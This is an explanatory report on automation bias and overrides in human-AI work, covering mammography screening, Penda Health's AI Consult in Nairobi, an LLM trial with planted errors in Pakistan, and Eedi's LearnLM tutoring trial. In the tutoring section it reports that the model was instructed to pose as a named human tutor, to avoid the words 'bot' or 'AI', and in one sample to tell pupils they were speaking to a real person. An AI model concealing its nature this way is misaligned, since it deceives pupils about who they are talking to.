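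A British experiment avoided some of these problems by using a commercial AI product and testing the same people with and without it. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had 10 readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided and then again with AI six weeks later. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 healthy women whom it had wrongly flagged. On the cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71 per cent unaided to 39 per cent with AI.

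The false alarms had the opposite effect. Readers correctly passed only 21 per cent of the wrongly flagged women as healthy without AI, and 39 per cent with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram with three AI marks, scored 35, 35 and 10 out of 100 for suspicion. Six of the 10 readers marked something for recall without the AI, but only two did with it. Perhaps the low scores reassured them about something that had looked worrying.

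The Allegheny screeners, by contrast, coped better with missing warnings than with false ones. The difference may arise because a caller could alert the screeners to a danger, whereas a radiologist can only find an unmarked tumour by searching the image. The eye-tracking data suggest that radiologists searched slightly less when the AI had left a cancer unmarked, with fixations falling from 0.47 to 0.44 per second. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, notes that the readers had little experience with AI support, so they may not have known how much to trust it.

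Training seems to help in some settings. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Residents early in their training made the correct decision about what to do next 77 per cent of the time when the estimate was right and 45 per cent when it was wrong. Advanced residents were correct about 90 per cent of the time either way. But the residents read descriptions rather than images, and the wrong estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points, so an advanced resident could tell from the text that something was wrong, a clue the experienced NHS readers did not have.

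In a pathology study, *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI. The AI improved their estimates overall, but in about 7 per cent of cases, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after wrong advice. Time pressure did not make these switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. The 7 per cent rate is far lower than the mammogram experiment might suggest, partly because it counts only right answers that experts changed after wrong advice, while the mammogram figures also include images the radiologists might have misjudged anyway.

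### Results from screening programmes

The largest field study, PRAIM by Eisemann and colleagues, covered 461,818 women at 12 sites in Germany between July 2021 and February 2023. Its 119 radiologists could choose for each examination whether to use software from the company Vara. The software tagged more than half of all examinations as normal and applied a safety net to the most suspicious 1.5 per cent. The Swedish trial MASAI randomly assigned women to AI-supported or standard reading. With AI support, one radiologist read examinations that the AI scored 1 to 9 and two read those it scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. Another German study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* by Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), kept both radiologists and added the AI as an independent third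 reader for 15,356 women.

| Study | Cancers found per 1,000 women, without and with AI | Women recalled per 1,000, without and with AI | Radiologists' work with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM | 5.7 and 6.7 | 38.3 and 37.4 | Two readers for every woman |
| MASAI | 5.0 and 6.4 | 20 and 22 (first 80,033 women) | 44% less reading |
| AI as third reader | 6.8 and 7.5 | 45 and 55 | Two readers for every woman, and 61% more consensus cases |

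MASAI provides the strongest evidence because its researchers assigned women at random and followed them until the next screening round. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews all three of the trial's main analyses. Interval cancers were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76), although one radiologist instead of two read many of the women's mammograms. Sensitivity was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without it, and specificity, the share of healthy women correctly passed as healthy, was 98.5 per cent in both groups. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. It also compared two whole ways of working, so it does not show whether radiologists improved the result when they disagreed with the AI.

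In PRAIM, the safety net issued 2,233 prompts for a radiologist to reconsider. Radiologists accepted 1,077 and overrode the other 1,156. The accepted prompts led to 541 recalls and the detection of 204 cancers. That is about 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the estimated total gain of 1.0, which suggests that the prompts account for most of the benefit. Eisemann and colleagues had not yet followed up the women in the overridden cases. Some of those overrides spared a healthy woman a recall, and others may have left a cancer undetected.

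The German figures warrant some caution. Some radiologists used the AI software to read the examinations it had tagged normal, then switched to their usual viewer for the rest, partly because that viewer had a better zoom and partly because it let colleagues see their annotations at the consensus conference. As a result, the AI group contained more of the easy cases. The raw detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, and the larger difference in the table appears only after a statistical adjustment. Much of the gain also came from very early tumours confined to the milk ducts, some of which might never have become dangerous. Vara's staff co-wrote the study.

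Newer results from the United States are broadly similar, but recalls rose. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports on general radiologists, who read most American mammograms but do not specialise in them. With AI, they recalled 10.4 per cent of women instead of 9.06, and the share of recalled women who had cancer rose from 3.38 to 3.89 per cent. These figures imply about 4 cancers found per 1,000 women screened instead of 3. The lead author works for DeepHealth, which sells breast imaging AI.

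### When overrides make results worse

In these programmes, AI helped radiologists find more cancers. They might have found still more, or recalled fewer healthy women, if they had overridden the AI less often.

*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, analysed mammograms from 54,991 women in a Stockholm trial. Two radiologists and an AI system read each woman's mammograms independently, and a flag from any of them sent the case to a panel for a consensus discussion. When one radiologist alone had flagged a woman, the panel recalled her in 14.2 per cent of cases, and 3.4 per cent of those recalled had cancer. When only the AI had flagged her, the panel recalled her in 4.6 per cent of cases, but 22 per cent of those recalled had cancer. Recalls after AI-only flags found 19 cancers, while the more numerous recalls after flags from a single radiologist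 found 9.

Given the large gap, the panel probably needed more convincing when the AI had raised the flag, and some of the 1,800 women whose AI flags it dismissed may have had cancer. Dembrower told the trial hospital, Capio S:t Göran, that radiologists tend to agree with one another because they see the same things. But the recalled women may have been those with the clearest signs, in which case the dismissed flags would include few cancers. In AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the researchers add that the AI may pick up signs that are less obvious to a radiologist, so a low recall rate need not reflect mistrust. Their planned analysis of interval cancers should help to show whether the panel missed many cancers.

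Radiologists in PRAIM sent 8,032 examinations that the software had tagged as normal to the consensus conference. The panel recalled 1,905 of these women, and 20 had cancer, so it recalled about 94 women without cancer for each cancer found. The figure for the whole AI group was about six. Eisemann and colleagues also calculated the results if no radiologist had read the examinations tagged normal. Compared with ordinary double reading, the programme would have found 16.7 per cent more cancers, slightly below the actual gain of 17.6 per cent, and recalls would have fallen by 15 per cent instead of 2.5 per cent. Radiologists would have had 57 per cent less reading to do.

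Some of the 8,032 referrals were not overrides, because often only one of the two radiologists used the AI software and the other never saw the tag. Whether the referrals were worthwhile depends on how many unnecessary recalls a programme should accept to find one more cancer. A recalled woman without cancer has some anxious days and perhaps a needle biopsy, while a missed cancer can be fatal, so 94 to one is not obviously too many. But most programmes would find more cancers by putting the same effort elsewhere, such as into the safety-net prompts that radiologists rejected.

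Experiments outside breast screening have found more general reasons why an expert working with AI may do worse than AI alone. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues gave professional radiologists chest x-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but on average the predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own opinions, and treated the two as independent although both were based largely on the same x-ray. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can unlearn these habits, hospitals should usually give a case either to a radiologist or to the AI and rarely to both. Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of the study, later proposed with Eric Topol that radiologists and AI should have separate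 jobs.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. Sánchez describes a trial that fits this pattern, in which GPT-4 scored 92 per cent on written diagnostic cases, while doctors scored 76 per cent with its help and 74 without it.

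Radiologists may be becoming less accurate than AI at reading mammograms. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of 115,973 NHS mammograms, compared Google's system with the first human reader. Of the cancers diagnosed up to 39 months later, the AI caught 54.1 per cent and the reader 43.7 per cent, with nearly the same specificity. However, even a weaker reader can help if the two miss different cancers. In the German study with AI as a third reader, the AI alone found 10 of the 115 cancers, and the radiologists found 13 that the AI had not flagged. Four of those 13 were triple-negative, an aggressive type, while the nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were all of a slower-growing type. These numbers are small, but they suggest that removing the radiologists would do more harm than a count of missed cancers implies.

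### Order, displayed confidence and case mix

The order in which radiologists see the images and the AI output affects which errors they make. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, advises residents to form their own opinion before opening the AI output, so that it cannot anchor them. PRAIM's safety net enforced this order by appearing only after the radiologist had judged the images normal. But the normal tags appeared in the worklist before anyone opened the images. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with a normal tag, 30 seconds on those without one and 99 seconds on those where the safety net appeared.

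Reading tagged examinations faster saves time, but it may also make radiologists miss cancers, as happened in the NHS experiment. PRAIM provides some evidence of this. Among examinations that the AI classed as normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 women in the AI group, where at least one radiologist used the AI software, and 25 in 107,164 women in the control group, where nobody saw the tags. The detection rate in the AI group was a little over half that in the control group. This evidence is weak because the comparison rests on only 45 cancers and the radiologists chose which examinations to read with AI, but follow-up of these women could test whether cancers were missed.

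AI may also read first, with a person checking its work. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, showed four radiologists the annotations of a first reader, either a colleague or an AI system. Final accuracy was lower when the AI read first (80.8 per cent, compared with 85.0 per cent when a colleague did), mainly because the AI had raised more false alarms. The second readers were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion from the AI as an equally wrong one from a colleague, and they made more corrections when they knew whether a colleague or the AI had read first.

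The second readers' overrides were worthwhile by the arithmetic set out earlier. Human and AI first readers together made 446 errors in 1,760 readings. The second readers corrected 213 of these errors but changed 68 correct readings to incorrect ones, which reduced the total to 301. They corrected false alarms more successfully than missed cancers. They found 20 of the 52 cancers that a first reader had missed, and dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked.

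Reading a mammogram both before and after seeing the AI's output takes longer than reading it once. The choice of routine may also matter in court, and researchers have tested how mock jurors judge each one. Reading twice does not ensure that radiologists take the AI seriously. The breast specialists whom Lebovitz and colleagues observed formed their own opinions first, then dismissed most of the AI's marks at a glance.

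Designers can also show how confident the AI is. RSNA reports that the Dratsch team suggested displaying a probability with each output, and the low scores in the NHS experiment may have helped readers to reject false alarms. But a low score on a real cancer could also reassure them. Pesapane warns that an output of 87 does not mean an 87 per cent chance of cancer, so radiologists can misread the number unless they know how it relates to actual cancers. AuntMinnieEurope's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a design that instead uses the AI's confidence to divide the work. The AI makes the recall decision alone when it is confident, with no chance of an override, and two radiologists read the rest.

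Finally, results depend on the mix of cases. Researchers add extra cancers and AI errors to test sets because ordinary screening contains too few to study, so readers have many more errors to correct than they would at work. They may also become more inclined to suspect cancer. The study by Sossavi and colleagues included 95 cancers among 220 women. In a normal screening population, its readers' decisions would mean recalling 208 women per 1,000 with the AI reading first and 168 with a colleague reading first, while PRAIM's radiologists recalled fewer than 40. The mix also affects comparisons between radiologists and AI. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Breast Imaging, notes that AI outperformed radiologists in test sets but performed about as well as they did in consecutive cases from real screening.

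An AI system's error rate can also change between hospitals or after an update. When Google's system was installed at 12 sites for the NHS study, the threshold at which it flagged a case had to be recalibrated. The radiologist Paola Clauser, quoted by Hall, warns that people used to a good system may overlook such changes, and she recommends that every institution regularly test its AI on its own patients. A radiologist who sees only a few cancers a month would struggle to notice the change from daily experience.

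In November 2026, Britain began a trial that will test much of this on a larger scale. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* says that nearly 700,000 women will take part over three years, and that one specialist instead of two may review most images. A human will still read every scan, but where only one specialist does so, no second radiologist can catch a cancer that both the AI and the first reader have missed.

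## Clinicians using a language-model assistant in Nairobi

AI Consult, an assistant used in Nairobi primary care clinics, checks what a clinician has already written in the patient's record. In breast screening, by contrast, the software and the radiologist analyse the same image, and the software's result often appears first. AI Consult runs on a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Penda Health, the social enterprise that developed it, has 16 clinics and records more than 1,000 visits a day. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. They treat patients of all ages for everything from coughs to chest pain, often with no senior colleague to ask.

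### From a button to a traffic light

The first version of AI Consult, launched in February 2024, suggested possible diagnoses, tests and treatments only when a clinician pressed a button. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that its use rose from 4 to 47 per cent of visits within eight months. But some clinicians said they consulted it only on complex or ambiguous cases. A clinician who is confident in a wrong diagnosis has no reason to ask for advice, so Obong’o and colleagues advised developers to look for alternatives to advice on request.

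The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs in the background. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) explains that whenever a clinician finishes a key field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. A green tick means no concern. A yellow bell means a moderate concern, which the clinician may open or ignore. A red alert is a pop-up that the clinician must view and acknowledge before either changing the decision or leaving it as it is. Overriding a red alert therefore takes little effort, unlike overriding a hospital sepsis alert that starts a compulsory protocol.

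Penda took several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first tried running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and going back on it was awkward. An early design also had no green tick, so clinicians sat waiting in case a warning appeared.

Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's heart through a stethoscope. She says she would have missed it on any other day, and credits AI Consult with helping her. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. AI Consult receives only what the clinician types, so it could not have heard the sound itself.

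The assistant can also misread its input in ways that a local clinician would recognise at once. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version expanded "FGC", shorthand for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95 per cent as abnormal, although lower readings are expected in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 metres above sea level.

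### The 2025 study

Penda gave the second version to half its clinicians from 30 January to 18 April 2025 and studied the results with OpenAI. It assigned clinicians at random within each of 15 clinics, 57 to work with the alerts and 49 to work without them. For the second group, the software ran in a "shadow mode" that recorded the alerts it would have shown. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, but their figures for the two groups add up to 39,579.

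A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. After a month for clinicians to get used to the tool, those with alerts made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from roughly 35 to 29 per cent of visits, and treatment errors from roughly 57 to 50 per cent.

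The random assignment makes this fairly strong evidence that the tool improved the notes, but the evidence that it improved care is weaker. The raters saw only the written record, and AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, a typical note ran to about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without. A rater might well score the same treatment higher when the note explains it better. Two doctors who rated the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than they would by chance. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the raters.

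Patients' reports differed little between the two groups. When Penda telephoned them eight days later, 3.8 per cent of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others. Chance could easily explain the gap, and fewer than 40 per cent of patients gave an answer. Patients' behaviour may also be a poor guide to the quality of care. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9 per cent, compared with 12.3 per cent of the others), perhaps because they had been hoping for medicine. A clinician who drops an unnecessary antibiotic after a red alert may therefore have a less satisfied patient.

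The median visit also took longer with the tool, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. The difference was largest in visits where the software ran many checks. Overriding an alert was quicker than acting on it, because acting on it could mean taking more history or rewriting a prescription.

Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, two of them about deaths. One patient who died was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician had the tool. The software had issued red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but Penda could not establish whether the clinician saw them, because pop-ups were unreliable in the first weeks. The other was a young adult with chest pain. The software generated red alerts for this patient too, but the clinician could not see them because they were in the group without the tool. Penda's reviewers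 found no case in which the software's advice had caused harm.

### Unresolved red alerts

Penda tracked overrides with its "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which at least one part of the record was still red at its last check. If a clinician changed a decision after an alert, the software checked it again and usually returned yellow or green. If the clinician changed nothing, the visit stayed red.

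At the start, 35 to 40 per cent of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician had the tool, so showing the alerts to clinicians made almost no difference. Penda's managers reviewed the alerts, found them generally sound and began coaching clinicians. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained how they used the tool, and staff discussed cases in which an alert had improved a patient's care. Managers also sent each clinician their own rate of unresolved red alerts and its ranking against their colleagues' rates. The rate fell to 20 per cent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40 per cent among those without.

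Coaching was probably not the only cause, because Penda also fixed the slow responses and unreliable pop-ups during the first month. Some of the early "overrides" were alerts that nobody saw or that arrived too late. The reduction in treatment errors was larger after coaching began (13 per cent, compared with 4 per cent before), but the uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap.

The rate also counts every override as a failure, even when the clinician was right. One clinician complained of getting a red alert for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. The doctors' ratings give an idea of how often the alerts were justified.

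| Last alert for that part of the visit | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

The colours tracked quality, except for tests, where the error rate was about 30 per cent whatever the colour. But the raters found no diagnostic error in more than half the visits with an unresolved red alert about the diagnosis. Some of those alerts were probably wrong, and in those cases the clinician was right to leave them unresolved.

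The rate may have fallen because clinicians had learned from the alerts and would now treat patients better even without the software. It may also have fallen because they had started changing whatever the software flagged, since their managers were counting. Most of the advice was sound, so either change would reduce errors, and the lower error rates don't show which one occurred. The results would differ only when the advice was wrong or the software was switched off.

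Korom and colleagues offer another measure as evidence of learning. The share of visits in which the first check of any part of the record was red fell from 45 to 35 per cent among clinicians with the tool, and stayed at 45 to 50 per cent among those without it. Clinicians had not yet received advice on that part of the visit, so they could not simply have been following it. This suggests learning, but part of what they learned may have been how to write notes that pass the tool's checks, for example by always entering the vital signs.

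The results of the best-performing clinicians are hard to interpret for the same reason. At the 10th percentile, the left-in-red rate fell from 20 per cent to zero. Clinicians who never leave a red alert unresolved may practise excellent medicine, or they may have stopped rejecting bad advice. Penda could find out which by having doctors review visits in which a clinician changed a sound decision after an alert, or by withdrawing the tool for a few weeks and observing the care.

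### The randomised trial of patient outcomes

A second trial began four days after the first study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned referral or a missed diagnosis.

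Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients with the tool and 2.0 per cent without it, but the mix of clinics differed greatly between the two groups. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. They had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so the result makes a large benefit unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) emphasises the better decisions. Reviewers did rate the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans more highly with the tool, although, as in the first study, they were rating notes.

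The trial may understate what the tool can do. Penda added no incentives to use it, whereas the 2025 results followed a coaching campaign. Many officers in the comparison group had presumably used the first version the year before, and anything they learned from it would shrink the difference between the groups.

A panel of six Kenyan family doctors judged both the advice and the clinician's response to it for 1,000 red alerts in the trial, which provides better data on overrides than the left-in-red rate. The panel rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases and as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinician's choice justified in only 284 cases.

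Clinicians departed from the advice at least in part in 805 cases, and the panel approved of at most 284 of those departures, or 35 per cent. Most overrides of red alerts in the trial were therefore mistakes in the panel's view. But the panel did not see the patients, so if a clinician gave only half the recommended treatment because the family could not afford the rest, and did not record this, the decision would look unjustified.

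In the earlier safety study by Agweyu and colleagues, thirty Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians had asked the first version of the assistant for a full consultation. Clinicians adopted 58 per cent of the harmful recommendations at least in part, but only 22 per cent of the beneficial ones. Inertia is a more likely explanation than a preference for bad advice. The researchers re-examined the 37 most serious cases and found that in most of them the model had failed to flag a mistake already in the clinician's notes. Clinicians could therefore "follow" such advice by leaving their plan unchanged, whereas they had to change it to follow good advice.

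### Doctors given wrong advice on purpose

The Kenyan studies include few cases in which the model proposed something clearly wrong. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomised trial in Pakistan that would create such cases deliberately. The results appear in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 doctors in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as the usual reference sources. Half the doctors received unaltered recommendations. The other half received recommendations into which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

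| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received. The adjusted figures are averages over all six cases, so if the errors did not lower scores in the three cases with sound advice, the reasoning score fell by about 28 points in the three with flawed advice. Reading the advice was optional, and about 70 per cent of participants read it, according to NEJM Clinician.

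The trial shows that doctors who have taken a course on AI can still be misled by its errors. Because every participant could consult the AI, the trial cannot show whether they would have done better without it. Half the cases in the second group came with wrong advice, far more than the 4 per cent of red alerts that the Kenyan panel considered unsafe or inappropriate. The cases were also fictitious, so doctors who doubted the advice could not re-examine the patient.

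### Deciding before the alert

GPT-4o supplied the advice in both countries, but the doctors in Pakistan could read a proposed diagnosis before settling on their own, while Penda's clinicians write down a diagnosis before the second version of AI Consult comments on it. This order should produce less deference, because a clinician who has already committed to a diagnosis can compare it with the alert, and the original decision stands if the clinician does nothing. An alert also usually points to a specific problem, such as a missing oxygen reading, which is easier to check than a complete diagnosis with a fluent argument for it. Clinicians still have to work out each case themselves, which should slow the loss of skill that Bainbridge described.

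Medical teachers are adopting the same order. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) describe a supervision method called DEFT-AI in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, in which trainees state their own reasoning before they see the AI's. In contrast, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested software that made suggestions while doctors were still questioning the patient and forming hypotheses, and reported signs of overreliance.

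No trial has compared the two designs directly, and the case for alerts has weaknesses. Clinicians followed 77 per cent of red alerts at least in part, so the alerts still influenced them even though they had decided first. Alerts were also frequent, and more than a third of visits still began with a red one at the end of the 2025 study. Whatever the design, managers can encourage deference if they rank staff by how many alerts they leave unresolved.

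The green tick carries a different risk, which is that a clinician who takes it as approval may stop looking for treatment errors. The NHS mammogram readers similarly missed more cancers when the AI had left them unmarked. Early users in Nairobi who waited to see whether a warning would appear were already treating its absence as information. Yet raters found treatment errors in a third of the visits where the last treatment check was green. In three of the safety reports, the software had failed to suggest a safer alternative, including for a medicine unsuitable in early pregnancy.

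Clinical officers in the trial kept full responsibility for decisions about patients, and Kenya's medical device regulator had decided that the product fell outside its remit. They may also find it harder to justify ignoring an alert as the tool becomes routine. Robert Korom of Penda told TIME that the findings had "shifted what we expect as standard of care within Penda". His colleague Sarah Kiptinness said Penda wanted to use the AI's feedback to tell individual clinicians which areas they should work on. That could help them learn, but it would also mean that their employer assesses them partly on the software's feedback.

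## Tutors approving AI-written messages to pupils in England

In a 2025 trial in English secondary schools, a language model drafted each message to a pupil in an online maths chat, and a human tutor then approved, edited or replaced it. This reversed the order used in the Nairobi clinics, where the clinician decides first and the software comments afterwards. No message reached a pupil until a tutor had acted, but approving a draft took less effort than rewriting it. Tutors approved about three quarters of the drafts, which does not by itself show that the model could have done the job without them.

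### Design of the trial

Eedi, a British company with an online maths platform that schools use in lessons, ran the trial with Google DeepMind from mid-May to the end of June 2025. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, McKee, Groot and colleagues (2025) report that 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five schools took part. The 17 tutors were all qualified teachers and worked remotely. The model, LearnLM, was a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with extra training for teaching.

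Pupils on Eedi work through short units of multiple-choice questions, in which each wrong answer corresponds to a known misconception. In the trial, the researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to receive a pre-written hint and 74 to receive tutoring when they got the first question of a unit wrong. For each chat with a pupil in the tutoring group, the platform chose at random whether the tutor would write the messages or supervise LearnLM. The same pupils and tutors therefore took part in both kinds of chat.

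LearnLM received the question, the pupil's wrong answer, an explanation of the misconception and the pupil's predicted score. Its instructions were to ask short Socratic questions, which lead pupils to find their own mistakes, and never to give the answer. Tutors had to revise each draft until they would be satisfied sending it themselves, and they were ultimately responsible for every message.

The instructions also told the model to pose as a named tutor and not to use the words "bot" or "AI". One sample reply, meant for rude pupils, reminded them they were speaking to a real person. The researchers had told pupils beforehand that tutors might use AI, but the screen looked the same in both kinds of chat. A pupil who received a bad message would probably have blamed the tutor. The results may also differ for a product openly labelled as AI, since *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026)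 found that students' experience of tutoring depends partly on who they believe is giving the feedback.

### Pupils' results

| Help after a wrong answer | Correct when retrying the question | Correct on the retry or a follow-up question | Correct on the first question of the next unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Tutor alone | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| Tutor supervising LearnLM | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

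Both kinds of chat clearly helped pupils correct the immediate mistake more than a hint did. The last column is the best test of learning, because the next unit covers a new topic. Pupils did 5.5 percentage points better on that unit after a supervised LearnLM chat than after a chat with a tutor alone, with a plausible range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. McKee and colleagues put the probability of a real advantage at 93.6 per cent. That figure may be slightly too high, because the comparison used about 700 chats with at most 74 pupils, and the analysis as described adjusted for each pupil's earlier performance but not for repeated chats with the same pupil.

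Bibi Groot, who co-led the study for Eedi, plausibly attributes the advantage to a difference in teaching style. The human tutors tended to diagnose a misconception and fix it as fast as possible, while LearnLM's questions made pupils work through their own reasoning (Eedi, *Five Things I Learned from Bibi Groot*). Groot also told The 74 that the supervised chats were longer on average (*AI Tutors, With A Little Human Help, Offer 'Reliable' Instruction, Study Finds*, The 74, in Black Enterprise, 2026). Some of the gain may therefore have come from extra time on the problem.

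No group in the trial received LearnLM's messages unchecked, so the trial cannot show whether the tutors' changes improved learning. The comparison also favoured the supervised chats in one respect, because tutors checked LearnLM's messages but nobody checked what tutors wrote on their own.

### What the tutors changed

Tutors sent 2,691 of LearnLM's 3,617 drafted messages (74.4 per cent) unchanged. The approval rate in the paper's summary is 76.4 per cent, which also counts messages with edits of only one or two characters. Eedi's press release gave 82.3 per cent, which is the sum of 74.4, 5.5 and 2.4. Eedi probably added these by mistake, since the last two are percentages of the edited drafts rather than of all drafts.

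Most of the smallest edits removed an emoji. But in one draft, LearnLM gave 2 instead of 3 as the highest common factor of 6 and 9, and the tutor corrected the digit. The 76.4 per cent figure includes this correction as an approval.

McKee and colleagues sorted the 926 changed drafts by the main reason for each change. A Google model proposed the first set of categories, and researchers and two expert tutors then checked them.

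Pacing accounted for 44.3 per cent of the changes. LearnLM often asked pupils to explain an answer they had already got right, and tutors stepped in to let them move on. All five tutors interviewed raised this problem. One said that pupils "just got frustrated, and then they lost complete interest in the question". Another 33.6 per cent of changes made a message clearer. For example, a tutor replaced a question about subtracting 0 from 20 on a graph with "So how many students are in the class?" Tone accounted for 19.5 per cent. Tutors removed emojis that seemed fake. They also greeted pupils they had helped before, which LearnLM could not do because it had no record of earlier chats.

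An experiment with a different AI tutor suggests that students may feel more stressed when nobody adjusts the pacing. News Anyway's *AI maths tutor keeps sixth formers working harder* (2026) describes a University of Cambridge study in which 149 students aged 16 to 18 attempted very hard maths problems. Afterwards, 19.2 per cent of those using the chatbot Khanmigo Lite, which the researchers called a "relentless digital coach", felt stressed, compared with 5.8 per cent of those with a human tutor.

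It is less certain that the pacing edits helped pupils learn. If Groot is right that pupils gained from having to explain their reasoning, tutors may sometimes have cut short the questions that produced this benefit. But the edits may equally have kept bored pupils from giving up. A trial that randomly allowed or blocked such edits and compared pupils' later results would show which effect was larger.

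### How the tutors saw their role

Fourteen of the 17 tutors chose help with supporting several pupils at once as LearnLM's most useful feature. Three of the five interviewed tutors said they had learned from the drafts. One, who had previously tried to identify a pupil's misconception herself, began asking pupils why they had chosen their answer. Another compared the experience to watching a colleague teach.

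Groot's surveys also found that some tutors remained unsure throughout and that a small group of sceptics worried about their future. The costs make their concern understandable. McKee and colleagues estimate that the AI processing for a supervised chat cost less than half a penny, while the tutor's time cost about 86 pence. A company that wants to make such tutoring much cheaper would therefore have to reduce the time tutors spend checking messages.

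### What the approval rate can show

The simplest explanation for the high approval rate is that most drafts were good. The pupils' results support this, and tutors who deleted a single emoji were evidently reading at least some drafts closely. Professionals also do not always approve AI-written messages at high rates. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots used few AI-drafted replies to patients and nearly always had to edit them.

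A tutor can notice the tone of a message and still miss a mistake in the maths. McKee and colleagues report no harmful content and only five factual errors, or 0.1 per cent of drafts. Eedi's press release called this a full audit of all messages, but the paper describes a search of only the 926 drafts that tutors had changed. That search would have missed any error in a draft that a tutor approved unchanged. The five errors therefore cannot show what share of wrong drafts tutors overrode, which the override arithmetic requires.

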